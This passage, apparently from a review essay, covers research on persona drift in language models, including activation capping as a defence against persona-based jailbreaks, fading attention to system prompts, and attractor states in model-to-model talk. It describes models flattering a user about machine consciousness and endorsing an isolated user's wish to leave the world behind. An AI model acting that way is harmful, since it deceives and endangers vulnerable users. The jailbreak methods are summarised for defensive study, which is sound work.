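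A correlation of that size means position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest presumably depends on which role the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave any. Distance therefore seems to make harmful answers possible without making them likely. Zhong and Li's compliance direction also suggests that a compliant character can be close to the Assistant.

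These roles also came from an explicit instruction, which was still in the context when the harmful question was asked. The result shows that characters far from the Assistant are riskier on average, but not that gradually moving a model toward such a character through conversation has the same effect.

### Holding a model near the Assistant

If distance causes some of the harm, preventing it should make the model safer. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping, which is steering that acts only when the model has moved too far:

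h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is a layer's activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. Activations with a projection of 7 stay the same, because the minimum is then zero, while those with a projection of 3 move two units towards the Assistant. Lu and colleagues set τ near the average projection for ordinary Assistant answers and applied the cap in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

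The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to be someone likely to help, such as an experienced hacker, and then ask a harmful question. Without capping, attacks of this kind succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three models. Capping cut the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no real loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A 60% cut would lower an 80% success rate to 32%. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be a little smaller on new prompts.

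Unlike the correlations, this is causal evidence that something along the axis helps determine whether a model goes along with a harmful persona. But a persona-based jailbreak names the character outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Lu and colleagues did not measure the effect of capping on many-shot jailbreaking or Crescendo.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on slow escalation only in individual case studies. In one, a user became convinced over many messages that Qwen was conscious and that they had made a great discovery together. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In two others, increasingly isolated users confided in Qwen and in Llama. Qwen promised to be a constant companion, and Llama eventually endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. In each case, the model's position on the Assistant axis fell during the conversation.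 When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the models gave more measured answers and suggested that the isolated users seek out other people.

These conversations are closer to Crescendo than the persona-based jailbreaks are, because the problems developed over many turns. But a success rate can't be estimated from a few selected transcripts, and none of these three users was trying to get forbidden instructions. Testing whether a change of speaker explains Crescendo attacks would require applying capping to a large set of them, including some whose final request is openly harmful.

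### Fading attention to instructions

An older account explains drift without inference about character. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to be joyful. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the other copy's reply followed its system prompt.

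Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed them more consistently, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Both models are now outdated, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which several model architectures also followed instructions less as conversations grew longer.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. Each attention head divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens, so the system prompt shares that total with everything said since. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token prompt would get 10% of it in a conversation of 200 tokens and 1% in one of 2,000. In a head they examined in Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns.

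The researchers acknowledge that their evidence shows only that fading attention and drift occur together. They tried to reverse the decline by raising the system prompt's share of attention to a power below one, so that a power of one half, for example, turns a share of 4% into 20%. The model then followed its instructions better, about as well as when they kept repeating the system prompt. This shows that more attention to an instruction helps, but not that fading attention caused the drift, since more attention would help whatever the cause.

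Fading attention to the system prompt could matter for jailbreaks, since the prompt often contains safety instructions, but it poorly explains movement along the Assistant Axis. The models in those conversations had no system prompt to forget, since training makes the Assistant their default. If anything, a model that loses track of an assigned persona should return to the Assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a study in which models that forgot a user's constraints returned to their default way of responding.

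Li and colleagues also found that each chatbot gradually began to follow the instructions given to its partner, which it had never seen. Fading attention to its own prompt doesn't explain why it picked up that particular behaviour. Character inference doesn't explain it well either, because a cheerful user is weak evidence that the assistant is cheerful. The chatbot may have just continued the style of the preceding text.

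### Coding sessions with hundreds of turns

Fifteen turns is short by current standards. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions of up to 2,484 user turns, most of them software work with coding agents. At various points they copied the session, asked the model a question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length and layout. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the cautious manner of an assistant.

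In a test of one long coding session on 23 models, 17 showed a gap of at least 0.3 points between the session and a control that used filler text instead. Typically, a model that said it had no preference after the filler text named a favourite after the coding session.

Across the full set of sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly as the sessions went on. It did not reliably change when the software condensed the earlier conversation into a summary, which happened 169 times. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. The models seem to have responded early to the general kind of text they were reading, and hundreds of further turns added little. Bayes' rule would produce this pattern if the early evidence were strong enough to leave little doubt, but so would any quick adjustment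 of tone.

The size of the shift is uncertain. On the 57 sessions, the main judge gave an average gap of only 0.165. Five judges disagreed on the gap's direction, though every judge agreed on which models shifted more than others. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the Assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that it moved them away. These findings are compatible, because Lu and colleagues took their measurements while the models were answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. The shift that Ding and colleagues found is also mild. Models still identified themselves correctly, and behaviour such as naming a favourite language is harmless. They claim only a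 change in manner, and steering along the one internal axis they tested did not reproduce it.

### Models talking to models

Conversations between models show where drift leads when no person intervenes. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of one model debated, the conversations began alike and then moved towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept commenting on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping compare these end points to attractors, the states a physical system tends to settle into. They also mention a more dramatic case from 2025, when Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk together usually ended up thanking each other and expressing spiritual themes with almost no words.

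An attractor could come from gradual updating. If the model treats each reply as evidence about the speaker, a slight tendency in the first reply makes the second a little more extreme, and so on until the character stops changing. But an attractor could equally come from a default style that appears once the opening instructions no longer have much influence.

The evidence for separate end points is also weaker than one of the paper's measures implies. Ko and Geiping represented each final reply as a point. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own points. They treat scores above 1 as a sign of separation, and the eight models they compared scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both, so this score can't fall below 1, and two identical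 sets would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The better evidence is that repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places, and that the pattern persisted when the models had no assigned side.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. The influence was often lopsided. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual end points, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself. As in the chatbot experiments of 2024, models took on traits that only the other speaker had shown. Ko and Geiping measured text, not activations, so a model that borrowed its partner's phrasing would look the same as one that took on its partner's character.
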